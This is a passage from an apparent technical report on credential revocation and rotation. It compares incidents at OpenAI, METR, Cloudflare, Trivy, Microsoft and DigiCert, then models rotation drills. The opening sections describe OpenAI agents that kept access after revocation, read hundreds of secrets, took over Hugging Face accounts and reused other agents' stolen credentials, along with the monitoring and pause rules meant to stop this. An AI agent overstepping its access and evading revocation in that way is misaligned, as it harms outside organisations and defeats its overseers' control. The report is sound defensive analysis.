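OpenAI's plan to prevent another such incident focuses on isolation, monitoring, training and incident response. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is urgent and staff cannot show that it is false within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. Applying this second limit to the alert on 19 July would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the 956 secrets. The plan sets no time target for revoking or replacing credentials, which anyone who had copied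 them could still use after the activity was paused.

### METR's exposed provider key

METR (2026) reports that an outsider reached its exposed agent dashboard and stole a provider key, and that nobody noticed for three weeks that the key was in use. In March, a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently turned off the login, and the machine was open to the internet for several days. The attacker got the provider key from an agent and also added their own login key to the machine.

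METR could have seen the theft in its usage figures, but it regularly runs very large evaluations and was used to odd errors from providers. The provider had donated the credits, so METR received no alarming bill. The provider also didn't let users set a spending limit on this type of key.

Once staff realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the machine, preserved a copy for investigation and rotated every credential on it. If METR had rotated only the stolen API key, the attacker could have used their own login to get the replacement. An outside security company confirmed METR's findings, and METR's investigation found no compromise beyond the one key.

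In May, after a tip that attackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. After a few days it restored one without noticing a bug that could expose unpublished data. The attackers didn't try that service again, so METR didn't have an intruder return, as OpenAI did after its rebuild. In both cases, staff restored a service that still had a flaw they didn't know about.

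### Central revocation of the Drift tokens

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. Starting on 8 August 2025, attackers used Drift's stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts such records. On 20 August, Salesforce and Salesloft, which owns Drift, revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce.

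This spared customers from finding and revoking their own tokens, and it protected those who hadn't heard about the theft. But it cut Drift's connection to Salesforce for every customer, including those whose data the attackers had never accessed.

The revocation also covered only one issuer. Google's threat researchers later found that the attackers had used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. On 28 August the researchers advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

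Customers then had to search the stolen records for other credentials, because people sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them all, since revoking the Drift token did not disable them.

### How long the credentials stayed in use

The published dates allow a rough comparison of how long attackers or agents could use each type of access.

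| Access | First obtained or misused | Withdrawn | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June 2026 | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI: Artifactory signing key | 13 July 2026 | 20 July, by blocking Artifactory | 7 days |
| Hugging Face: known production credentials | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July | Up to 5 days |
| METR: provider key | March 2026 | After METR noticed the usage | 3 weeks |
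| Drift: tokens for Salesforce | 8 August 2025 | 20 August | 12 days |

The technical delay in revocation made little difference to these totals. In Leon's tests, Google API keys worked for up to 23 minutes after deletion, which is about 0.3% of five days. METR was unaware of the theft for almost all of its three weeks. At OpenAI, an alert arrived within a day of the first administrator access, so most of those nine days passed because staff chose not to stop the agents.

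Revocation delays would matter more to an organisation that detected a theft within minutes. The agents at Hugging Face took 26 minutes to share the first production credentials, and a 23-minute delay would take up most of that time.

### How far these cases can be trusted

OpenAI's own report is the main source for the revocation on 5 July and the events of 19 and 20 July, and OpenAI had a strong interest in how people judged its response. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's repost of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face's records provide an independent check on much of that period.

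The known extent of the incident also kept growing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May. The agents used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, but researchers found no evidence that this led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he found. Any count of the credentials the agents used may therefore be too low.

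Claims about what would have prevented the attack are harder to judge. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the agents in May could have prevented the attack. Both may be right, but responders did receive an alert on 27 June and let the agents continue.

The events of July show that revoking an agent's known credentials doesn't always end its access, and that agents can use credentials other agents stole, but not how often either happens. OpenAI was running persistent models with reduced safeguards on a hacking test, so the case is a poor guide to an ordinary office agent such as the release assistant. Companies that revoke a stolen key before anyone uses it rarely publish a report, so the published cases probably make responses look slower than they usually are.

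## Incidents in which rotation was incomplete or broke a service

OpenAI revoked the credentials it knew about, but its agents still got back in. Operators of conventional systems have made similar mistakes, and some have published detailed accounts. Others have revoked a credential while a service still needed it.

### Four missed credentials at Cloudflare

In October 2023 an intruder broke into the systems of Okta, which many companies use to manage their employees' logins, and took credentials belonging to customers, including Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2023) reported that it detected the intruder more than 24 hours before Okta told it of the breach, and that its responders identified the "complete scope" of the compromise. Okta says that on 19 October it sent customers guidance on rotating credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*.

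*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) reports that Cloudflare meant to rotate all of the thousands of leaked credentials but missed one token and three service accounts.

| Missed credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside support tool | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its wiki, bug database and source code |
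| Service account for Smartsheet, an outside planning tool | Administrator rights in the bug database |
| Service account for Bitbucket | The source code |
| Service account for an AWS environment | The systems behind Cloudflare's app marketplace, which had no link to customer data or the main network |

Cloudflare skipped these four because staff mistakenly believed that nothing used them. Prince and colleagues don't explain where that belief came from. If the credentials had been unused, that would have been a reason to revoke them first, because a verifier still accepts an unused credential and revoking it breaks nothing. Revocation would also have tested the belief, since any program using one of the accounts would have failed and someone would probably have complained.

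The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach. They could not get into Cloudflare's Okta login or customer dashboard, but the AWS account worked. The next day they used the Moveworks token to pass Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to log in to the Atlassian system behind it. This route needed both credentials, so rotating either one might have blocked it.

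Over the following days the intruder opened 36 tickets and 202 wiki pages, including tickets about secret rotation and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's and would have kept working even if Cloudflare had removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a program for controlling a machine remotely, and downloaded 76 code repositories to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the copies left its network and assumed they had.

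An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. The team disabled the account at 16:35 and found the fake employee at 17:23. But the intruder's last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, more than 18 hours after the team disabled the Smartsheet account, and Sliver remained on the server until 11:59. A test on the first evening to confirm that the Smartsheet account no longer worked would have passed while the intruder still had access.

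### The rotation of 5,000 credentials that followed

Cloudflare then rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 of them. It also examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. A large part of the technical staff worked on this from 27 November until 5 January. CrowdStrike, an outside security company, investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

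Four overlooked credentials led to almost six weeks of work. Prince and colleagues don't say whether the mass rotation broke any programs, so their report gives no evidence of how many hidden dependencies a company of this size has.

Missing four credentials out of thousands is a low error rate, but a large rotation needs a much lower one. If a team overlooks each credential with probability *m*, the chance that it overlooks none of *n* credentials is

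(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With 5,000 credentials and a 0.1% chance of overlooking each one, the team has less than a 1% chance of a complete rotation. For a 95% chance, it could overlook only about one credential in 100,000. These figures assume that errors are independent, so they somewhat understate the chance of a complete rotation. Cloudflare's four omissions, for example, had a single cause, and a rule against exempting "unused" credentials would have prevented all of them.

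After attackers stole the Drift tokens in 2025, Cloudflare acted more broadly, disconnecting every outside product from its Salesforce account, including those with no known link to the theft. It then issued new secrets for all services and began rotating them weekly. A rule this broad doesn't depend on anyone knowing which integrations are in use.

### Trivy: a rotation spread over several days

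Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free program that scans software for known security flaws. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build software. In late February 2026, an automated attack exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's code repository and stole a token for a service account called aqua-bot. At least 33 of Aqua's workflows used that token, according to Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

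The Trivy team disclosed the attack on 1 March and rotated credentials. On 19 March attackers used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that the earlier rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and says the attacker kept access through credentials that were still valid.

The security advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026) describes a rotation that lasted a few days and in which the Trivy team did not revoke all the credentials at once. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets as the team created them, though the advisory does not confirm that this happened.

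If the team overlooked an old credential, a negative test of every exposed credential would have found it. That test would not necessarily have caught an attacker who copied a replacement, because the old credentials might all have stopped working while the attacker used a new one that was supposed to work. Neither account names the credential, so we know that the rotation was incomplete but not exactly how the attacker got back in.

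*20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), an outside analysis, first reported that Aqua's team had never rotated the stolen aqua-bot token. Proulx corrected this after another researcher checked the history of a scheduled job that depended on the token. The job failed six times in a row from about 06:08 UTC on 28 February and worked again at 18:06 on 1 March, which suggests that someone replaced the token and took about 36 hours to give the job the new one. Aqua's response therefore seems to have left the attacker with access while also breaking one of Aqua's own programs.

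Snyk says the attacker used the stolen token to take over the repository on 1 March, but that was after the apparent rotation. Either that date is imprecise or the attacker already had another working credential. Proulx leaves open how the attacker got back in.

The order of replacement matters a lot in a rotation that takes days. Suppose the release assistant's company replaces its twelve reachable credentials in random order, and an intruder can use one of them to read the new secrets wherever the company stores them. On average, the company will replace five or six other credentials before that one, and the intruder can copy each replacement. If the company revokes that credential first, the intruder can't copy any replacements this way.

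### What the attackers did with Trivy

The attackers published a malicious Trivy release on 19 March. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub's build machines, so that each led to malicious code. That code searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

The malicious release was available for about three hours and the altered add-on for about twelve. More than 10,000 public workflow files refer to the add-on, though many of them won't have run during those hours. Aqua Security told anyone who might have run a malicious version to rotate every secret their build process could reach. One team's incomplete rotation therefore left many other organisations with secrets to rotate, and they too could miss some.

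Aqua says the Trivy team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but the advisory lists the add-on as compromised until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers returned again. They published two malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software, and made internal Aqua repositories public.

GitHub's advisory attributes the Docker Hub images to separately compromised credentials. Proulx had listed Aqua's Docker Hub token among the secrets exposed by the malicious build on 19 March, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used this copy. The list also included a signing key that Aqua had used since 2019 and, according to Proulx, had never replaced.

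The attackers also used the aqua-bot account to delete the public discussion in which people were coordinating their response to the February attack.

In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised that the team had not responded as effectively as it should have. By then the team had reset all its credentials, and it says that no previously issued credential was valid after that. A full reset is disruptive, but it meant the team no longer had to work out which credential it had missed.

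### Cloudflare's storage outage

An outage at Cloudflare's R2 storage service began with a routine credential rotation on 21 March 2025. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes the sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | The team creates a new credential and leaves the old one active |
| 20:19 | The team installs the new credential but omits the option that selects the production system, so it goes to a development copy |
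| 20:37 | The team deletes the old credential, which production is still using |
| 21:38 | Requests to the storage system begin to fail |
| 21:45 | An automated alert reaches the team |
| 22:15 | The team suspects that the new credential is spreading slowly and creates another |
| 22:30 | The team installs this one with the same option missing |
| 22:36 | The team checks production's release history and finds the mistake |
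| 22:45 | The team installs the credential in production, and service recovers |

For 67 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed. More reads would have failed if Cloudflare had not cached popular files. Other Cloudflare products store their data in R2, so customers could not upload images or videos, live video stopped, and some logs arrived up to 70 minutes late. Cloudflare lost no stored data.

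The team had let the old and new credentials overlap, as is usual, but deleted the old one without checking which one the production service was using. Staff relied on availability graphs, which looked normal because the service was still using the old credential successfully.

The graphs looked normal for an hour after the deletion because the storage system was slow to stop accepting the old credential. An intruder with a copy could have used it during that hour. The delay also led the team to suspect that the new credential had not been delivered properly, so it first tried to fix the problem by creating a third credential, which it again installed in the wrong place.

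Cloudflare's procedure called for monitoring only after the old credential was removed. Disabling it first and waiting a few minutes would probably not have revealed the mistake, since nothing failed for 61 minutes. Confirming which credential was in use would have been better and could have taken only a few minutes.

Cloudflare made this check compulsory after the outage. Its logs now record the last characters of the ID of the credential R2 uses, and staff must match them against the storage system's logs before deleting the old credential. Staff must also use a release tool that always sets the environment option. Written procedures now require two people to review the change, although Jones says that was already the unwritten standard. At the time of the report, Cloudflare was still building automatic tests of new keys and a graph of storage failures that excludes reads from temporary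 copies.

The log check is the most useful of these changes because it would catch a wrongly installed credential whatever the cause. It could also help with the problem Cloudflare had in 2023. In both cases, staff wrongly believed a credential was no longer in use, and a record of recent use could have shown otherwise.

### Why an outage can lead to a missed rotation

Customers notice an outage like the one at R2, and the team can trace it to the rotation that caused it, but failing to rotate a credential may have no visible effect for years. After a bad outage, it can therefore seem safer to stop rotating, as Microsoft did with one type of signing key.

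According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents, Microsoft had automated the rotation of signing keys for business accounts but still rotated those for consumer accounts by hand, and infrequently. It stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether in 2021, after a manual rotation was linked to a major cloud outage. Microsoft planned to move these keys to the automated system but had not done so by 2023. It also had no alert to warn staff that an active key was getting old.

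In May and June 2023 a group called Storm-0558, which the board links to China, used a key from 2016 to forge login tokens. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

The key should have given access only to consumer accounts. Microsoft published the public keys for consumer and business accounts at a shared address, and had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two sets of keys apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. An inventory that listed the key as "consumer accounts only" would have understated its access, as the PocketOS founder's description of his Railway token did.

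The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and had cleared cached data in other systems by 27 June, so that tokens made with the key would stop working there too. Storm-0558 switched to phishing almost immediately, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens no longer worked. The board also says Microsoft discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June, which is hard to reconcile with the key being invalidated on 24 June.

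The evidence doesn't quite show that the 2021 outage caused the 2023 intrusion. Microsoft had intended to retire this key in March 2021, and the board attributes the delay to difficulties in strengthening the consumer key system, without mentioning the outage as a reason. Microsoft also doesn't know how or when Storm-0558 got the key. If verifiers had stopped trusting the key in 2021, a stolen copy would have been useless in 2023, though an intruder who could steal one signing key might also have been able to steal its successor.

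Stopping rotation also makes the next rotation more likely to break a service. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone connects an unrecorded program to a credential, the chance of at least one such connection after five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. People who remember how the credential works may also have left by then. A team that stops rotating after an outage therefore has more reason to fear the next attempt, and may postpone it again.

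Cloudflare avoided this trap after the R2 outage by changing its procedure and continuing to rotate credentials. A team can reasonably pause rotation while it repairs a faulty process, but the pause needs an end date, a named owner and an alert if the credential is still active after that date.

### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

An organisation can't always choose when to rotate. On 29 July 2024 DigiCert, a large certificate authority, announced that it had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, or about 12 per customer.

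The problem was in how DigiCert had confirmed that customers controlled their domain names. One method requires the customer to publish a random value in the domain's public records. Industry rules require that value to start with an underscore, which DigiCert had omitted in some cases. The rules also require a certificate authority to revoke certificates with this kind of fault within 24 hours, even if nobody has misused them.

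Some customers could not replace their certificates that quickly. DigiCert said they included operators of critical infrastructure, telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare systems, and that revoking their certificates immediately would interrupt important services. Alegeus, a healthcare payments company, obtained a temporary court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert allowed delays in exceptional cases until 3 August, five days after the announcement.

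A customer might miss a 24-hour deadline because it doesn't know every machine that holds a certificate, or because it needs approval or a maintenance window to restart machines it does know about. The number of certificates doesn't show how common each cause was, so the case is better evidence of slow replacement than of hidden dependencies.

The deadline also seems harsh if the risk of misuse is weighed against the harm from an outage, as it was earlier for emergency rotation. Nobody was known to have stolen a key, so misuse was unlikely, while an outage at a hospital could be very harmful. The argument for a strict rule is that browsers trust these certificates on behalf of everyone, and a certificate authority can't reliably judge the risk for thousands of separate customers. Customers who expect exceptions also have less reason to automate replacement, and the next revocation might involve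 stolen keys. Certificate authorities have since been required to rehearse mass revocation.

### What an earlier test could have found

Like the agent incidents, these published cases are a selected sample and can't show how often rotations fail. If no intruder uses a credential that a company missed, the company may never discover the mistake. Cloudflare appears twice partly because it publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own mistakes. Most of the accounts come from the organisation at fault, although CrowdStrike checked Cloudflare's investigation in 2023 and an outside board investigated Microsoft.

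The last column of the table also relies on hindsight. Before the failure, each team would have had to choose the right test from many others.

| Case | What was unknown | How it came to light | Could an earlier test have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | That four credentials believed to be unused were in use | An intruder used them, and a change to an administrator group set off an alert | Yes. Negative tests of all the leaked credentials would have shown that these four still worked |
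| Trivy, the attacker's access | Which credential still gave access after the March rotation | Attackers published malicious versions | Possibly. Negative tests would have found an overlooked credential but not a copied replacement |
| Trivy, the scheduled job | That the job needed the new aqua-bot token, or that nobody had delivered it | The job failed six times | Yes. Running each job that used the token straight after the change would have exposed the failure |
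| R2, 2025 | Which credential the production service was using | Staff read the release history 58 minutes into the outage | Yes. The storage system could have identified the credential before its deletion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | That a consumer signing key could open business email | The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail | Yes. Microsoft could have tried a consumer-signed token on a business test account, and an alert on key age would have flagged the old key |
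| DigiCert, 2024 | Which customers could not replace certificates within 24 hours | Customers objected after the announcement | Yes. Each customer could have timed a practice replacement |

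## Rotation drills and the dependencies they reveal

An inventory lists only the programs that someone has recorded as using a credential. Revoking the credential affects every program that uses it, so the failure of an unrecorded program reveals the missing entry. This is the main argument for a rotation drill, a planned exercise in which an organisation revokes and replaces many credentials as if in an emergency.

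### When an unrecorded consumer reveals itself

The argument depends on three conditions. First, verifiers have to refuse the old credential, which may happen well after staff revoke it. In Cloudflare's storage outage, for example, nothing failed for an hour. Second, the consumer has to try the old credential during the observation period. Third, someone has to notice the failure and trace it to the drill. A backup job that writes "login failed" to a log nobody reads meets the first two conditions but not the third.

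The length of the observation period matters a great deal. If a consumer uses a credential once every *I* hours, a drill that lasts *w* hours and starts at a random time will include at least one use with probability

min(1, *w*/*I*).

Suppose a company has 400 credential consumers, 32 of which appear in no record. Of those 32, 20 run every hour, 8 every week and 4 every 30 days. If staff notice every failure, the average number of unrecorded consumers that a drill should reveal is the sum of each one's probability of running during the drill.

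| Length of drill | Hourly jobs found (of 20) | Weekly jobs found (of 8) | Monthly jobs found (of 4) | Total (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 20.1 |
| 24 hours | 20 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 21.3 |
| 7 days | 20 | 8 | 0.9 | 28.9 |
| 30 days | 20 | 8 | 4 | 32 |

The first hour reveals 20 consumers, and the next 23 hours add only about one more. If staff noticed only three-quarters of the failures, the 24-hour drill would reveal about 16 consumers and the 30-day drill would reveal 24.

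These are averages, and real jobs tend to cluster. If all eight weekly jobs run on Sunday night, a 24-hour drill will reveal all of them on a Sunday and none on a Tuesday. A team that can spare only one day should choose one with many scheduled jobs, such as a Sunday at the end of a month.

A drill in which nothing fails doesn't prove that the records are complete. If an unknown program fails, it may belong to an intruder, so staff should identify it before giving it a new credential.

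### Kinds of hidden dependency

Hidden dependencies take several forms. The table gives an invented example of each at the release assistant's company.

| Kind | Example | What happens in a drill |
|---|---|---|
| Copied secret | An analyst pasted the database password into a spreadsheet's connection settings | The spreadsheet fails the next time it loads data |
| Shared account | The marketing team's script logs in with the web application's database account | The database refuses a login from an unexpected machine |
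| Pinned certificate | A partner's server accepts one exact client certificate and no other | The partner's server refuses the new certificate, although it is valid |
| Cached credential | A program read the password when it started and keeps its connection open | Nothing fails until the program restarts or reconnects |
| Rare job | An invoicing job runs once a quarter | The job may fail up to three months later |
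| Supplier | A supplier's system loads the company's new credentials only once a day | The connection fails until the supplier's next update |
| Circular dependency | The tool that installs new passwords needs the secrets-manager login that staff have just revoked | Staff can't install the replacements |

Failures involving cached credentials and rare jobs are the hardest to connect with a drill, because they may happen after staff have stopped watching. Staff can trigger some of these failures sooner by restarting long-running programs during the drill, but they can't do the same for a job they don't know about.

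A pinned certificate causes trouble only when staff install its replacement. Disabling the old certificate for a few minutes would reveal who uses it, but not that the partner's server will reject a new one. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine identities, notes that a rotation can also fail because a supplier's systems can't load the new credential immediately, even though everything inside the company is ready.

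### Why rotating credentials together reveals more faults

Rotating one credential at a time can hide a circular dependency, because all the other credentials still work and can help with the replacement. Suppose the tool that installs new passwords logs in with a client certificate, and the program that issues new certificates needs a database password. Staff can replace either the password or the certificate as long as the other still works. But if the company revokes both after a theft, it can't replace either, because each replacement depends on the other credential.

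The loops described earlier could let an intruder read the new secrets, whereas this kind locks out the company itself. The company needs a way in that depends on neither credential, such as an emergency account whose password is in a safe.

A credential may also be needed to obtain its own replacement. For example, a machine might use its current certificate to prove its identity when it requests a new one. That works in a planned rotation, because the old and new certificates overlap. In an emergency, staff revoke the old certificate first, so the machine can no longer request a new one. A company that always practises with an overlap won't discover this dependency in its drills.

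The release assistant could reach twelve credentials, which form 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations of any size. Staff can't test every combination, but withdrawing all twelve together covers every loop among them. That drill doesn't show which credentials form a loop, though, and one failure can hide another. If staff can't log in to the company network, they won't find out that the installation tool is also broken. They may have to repair the first fault and repeat the drill to find the next.

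Some faults depend on the order of the steps. For example, installing a new certificate might restart the web application, which makes it reread its database password. The restart is harmless by itself, but if another team has disabled the old database account and not yet delivered the new password, the application will restart with a password that no longer works. This can happen even if each team follows a correct procedure.

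A mass rotation also puts pressure on staff. If 30 teams each need 20 minutes from one of two database administrators, the last team will wait almost five hours, a delay that a single rotation would not reveal.

### Comparing the forms of exercise

The exercises below range from a meeting to a full rehearsal. Before starting one, staff should agree on a stopping rule that defines when they must end the exercise or restore the old credentials.

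| Exercise | What it can find | Main risk | Stop when | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: staff talk through an emergency | Missing owners, unclear authority and steps nobody knows how to perform | Staff trust a plan that nobody has tried | The meeting ends, with every open question assigned to someone | Steps without an owner, time taken to decide |
| Log review | Consumers whose use appears in the logs | Staff overlook rare or unlogged uses | The logs cover the longest known interval between uses | Unknown consumers, share of log entries traced to a program |
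| Brief disabling | Frequent consumers, and alerts that don't work | A short outage | An important service fails or the agreed time runs out | Time to last refusal, unknown consumers, time to restore access |
| Staged rotation, one group at a time | Rarer consumers, pinned certificates and failed deliveries | An outage in one group | Nobody can identify a failing program within an agreed time | Unknown consumers in each group, credentials still accepted |
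| Full mass rotation | Circular dependencies, faulty ordering, overloaded staff and issuers | A wide outage, perhaps with no quick way back | The emergency account fails or an essential service exceeds its outage limit | Time to last refusal, unknown consumers, credentials still accepted, time until every consumer recovers |

The time to last refusal is the longest residual validity among the old credentials. An unknown consumer is one that the drill exposed but no record listed. Negative tests after the deadline show how many old credentials are still accepted, which should be zero.

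These measures have to be read together. A drill that exposes no unknown consumers is weak evidence that none exist if a negative test shows that most of the old credentials still work, because any consumer using those credentials would have kept running.

Disabling a credential briefly can reveal many of the jobs that depend on it if staff choose the times well. A ten-minute test has a one in six chance of interrupting an hourly job, so it would reveal about three of the 20 hourly consumers in the example. Six such tests at random times would reveal about 13. If staff instead cover a different ten minutes of the hour on each of six days, they will find all 20 without planning any interruption longer than ten minutes, provided that each job runs at the same minute every hour. This works only if verifiers stop accepting the credential soon after it is disabled, so it would fail with the older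 Google API keys that Leon tested, which usually kept working for longer than a ten-minute test.

A stopping rule also only helps if staff can reverse what they did. They can re-enable a disabled account, but a certificate authority can't undo the revocation of a public website certificate. In a drill with internal certificates, it is safer to block the old certificate at the company's own servers first and revoke it at the end.

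### Do logs make drills unnecessary?

Logs can identify most consumers with less disruption than a drill, which is a good reason to review them first. In the example, 30 days of complete logs would contain all 32 unrecorded consumers. If staff identify 24 of them from the logs, at most eight unrecorded consumers can fail in the drill.

However, logs of credential use don't show what happens when a program loses a credential. The program may switch to a second one, or it may stop and cause three other services to fail. A verifier that checks signed tokens without contacting the issuer may also leave no central record.

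Logs are least useful for finding the credentials that recovery tools depend on. A tool that staff use only in an emergency may not appear in a year of logs, yet it may depend on one of the credentials they would revoke in that emergency. A drill that includes the recovery procedure would reveal that dependency.

### When is a drill worth the outage?

Drills can also cause the outages they are supposed to prevent. The 24-hour drill in the example would interrupt about 21 unrecorded programs. If watchful staff restore each one within 20 minutes, the drill causes seven hours of program downtime in total. In a real emergency, those 21 programs might each be down for three hours while staff work out what broke, or 63 hours in total. The drill therefore reduces expected downtime if the chance of an emergency rotation, before the findings go out of date, is greater than

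7/63 ≈ 11%.

A small company whose systems change every month may fall below that threshold. Reviewing logs or running the drill at a quiet hour reduces the disruption. The calculation also holds only if the company acts on the results. If nobody updates the records or repairs the programs, the drill causes seven hours of downtime without preventing any later.

A badly prepared drill may also make a team reluctant to rotate again, as Microsoft was with its consumer signing keys. NHIMG's *When does credential rotation create more risk than it reduces?* recommends mapping dependencies before rotating. This is sensible, but it can't be a strict precondition, because teams discover some dependencies only when the credential stops working.

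Hospitals and other services where a failure could injure someone shouldn't experiment on live systems without a tested fallback. They can practise on a copy, but staff build the copy from what they know, so it will probably be missing any program that appears in no record.

### Mozilla's proposal for random revocations

Certificate authorities argued about this trade-off in public. Mozilla decides which authorities its Firefox browser trusts, so it can impose conditions on them. In *MRSP 3.0*, Ben Wilson of Mozilla (December 2024) proposed that each year every authority revoke 30 randomly chosen working customer certificates within five days, as part of testing its plan for a mass revocation.

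The proposal followed a year of missed deadlines. Rob Stradling, a participant in the discussion, counted 30 incident reports of delayed revocation against 20 authorities in 2024. Another participant, Mike Shaver, argued that small, controlled revocations would expose weak points before they became security problems. He thought these revocations would mainly test customers, who have already agreed in their contracts that an authority may revoke a certificate within 24 hours or five days.

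Opponents raised several practical problems. Roman Fischer of SwissSign said his company's lawyers wanted to amend its contracts, which allowed revocation for security incidents and rule violations but not as a preventive test. Supporters answered that a revocation required by Mozilla would be a matter of compliance. Rich Salz suggested that authorities notify the chosen customers and issue replacements before revoking anything. Wilson was open to this but also wanted occasional tests in which customers generate new keys, as they had to after Heartbleed.

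Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo, a large certificate authority, objected to the sample size. With about 55 authorities, the rule would revoke 1,650 certificates a year out of roughly a billion, so each certificate would have a 0.000165% chance of selection. Such a small risk would persuade few customers to automate their systems. He added that Sectigo's staff would contact 30 customers personally, which they couldn't do for 30,000.

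Katerbarg is right that such a small risk gives customers little incentive to prepare, but 30 certificates could be enough to measure how well prepared they are. If 5% of an authority's certificates belong to customers who can't replace them in time, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%. The personal calls are a more serious problem, because with them the test would measure how customers respond to special treatment.

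The sample would also have to be random. Shaver warned that an authority would be tempted to redraw the sample if the first selection included an important customer, and suggested a public method of selection. Matt Palmer proposed that Mozilla choose the certificates itself, and do so only for authorities that had recently missed a deadline. An authority that had been late with 10,000 certificates would have to revoke about 10,000 more on demand.

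Dimitris Zacharopoulos preferred an exercise in which customers replace their certificates within five days while the old ones stay valid, which would avoid outages. Palmer replied that nobody could objectively measure whether customers had replaced them, and Shaver pointed out that an observer can't know every server behind a website. The same difficulty applies inside a company, where only refusing the old credential shows who still depends on it.

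On 3 February 2025, Wilson changed the proposal to allow tests that revoke no active certificates.

### The rules that followed

The revised requirement became part of Mozilla's policy. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* explains that authorities must maintain and test plans for revoking large numbers of certificates and have an outside assessor review them. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* gave authorities until 1 September 2025 to have a complete plan. Its sample plan, which authorities can adapt, treats an event as a mass revocation if it affects at least 100 certificates or 1% of the authority's active certificates.

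The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and software companies such as browser makers, then adopted a similar rule for all publicly trusted website certificates. According to the Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), 29 authorities and all three voting software companies supported it in July 2025, while one authority abstained and none opposed it. From 1 December 2025, authorities must state in their published practices that they keep such a plan, test it every year and learn from the results. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) later aligned Mozilla's wording with the Forum's.

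The rule, *5.7.1.2 Mass Revocation Plans*, requires each plan to cover nine subjects, including the conditions that trigger it, customer contacts, time targets and staff roles. The annual test can be a tabletop exercise, a simulation, a parallel test or a run in a test environment, but it must not revoke active customer certificates.

Such a test can show that an authority has outdated email addresses, or that it needs 30 hours to do what it must finish in 24. It can't reveal a forgotten server at a customer's site, because no certificate there stops working. That limits how much the rule could have helped in DigiCert's case, where customers couldn't replace their certificates in time.

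The participants disagreed about how much this matters. Fischer said authorities could have revoked on time but delayed because customers warned of harm. If so, practising the authority's procedure addresses the smaller part of the problem. Palmer replied that many delays had other causes and that his tests of live systems had found faults.

Mozilla's retreat from live revocation is not a strong argument against drills inside a company. When a certificate authority revokes certificates at random, it causes outages for its customers and the visitors to their websites, whereas a company that disables its own credentials takes most of the risk itself. The company can also choose when to run the drill and can usually restore access within minutes.

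### A planned change to the internet's root key

The largest published exercise similar to a rotation drill is a real key change in the Domain Name System (DNS), carried out slowly enough to watch for hidden dependencies. DNS translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Many of the servers that look up these addresses, called resolvers, check digital signatures that lead back to a single root key. Thousands of organisations run resolvers, and nobody has a complete list of the resolvers that trust a particular key.

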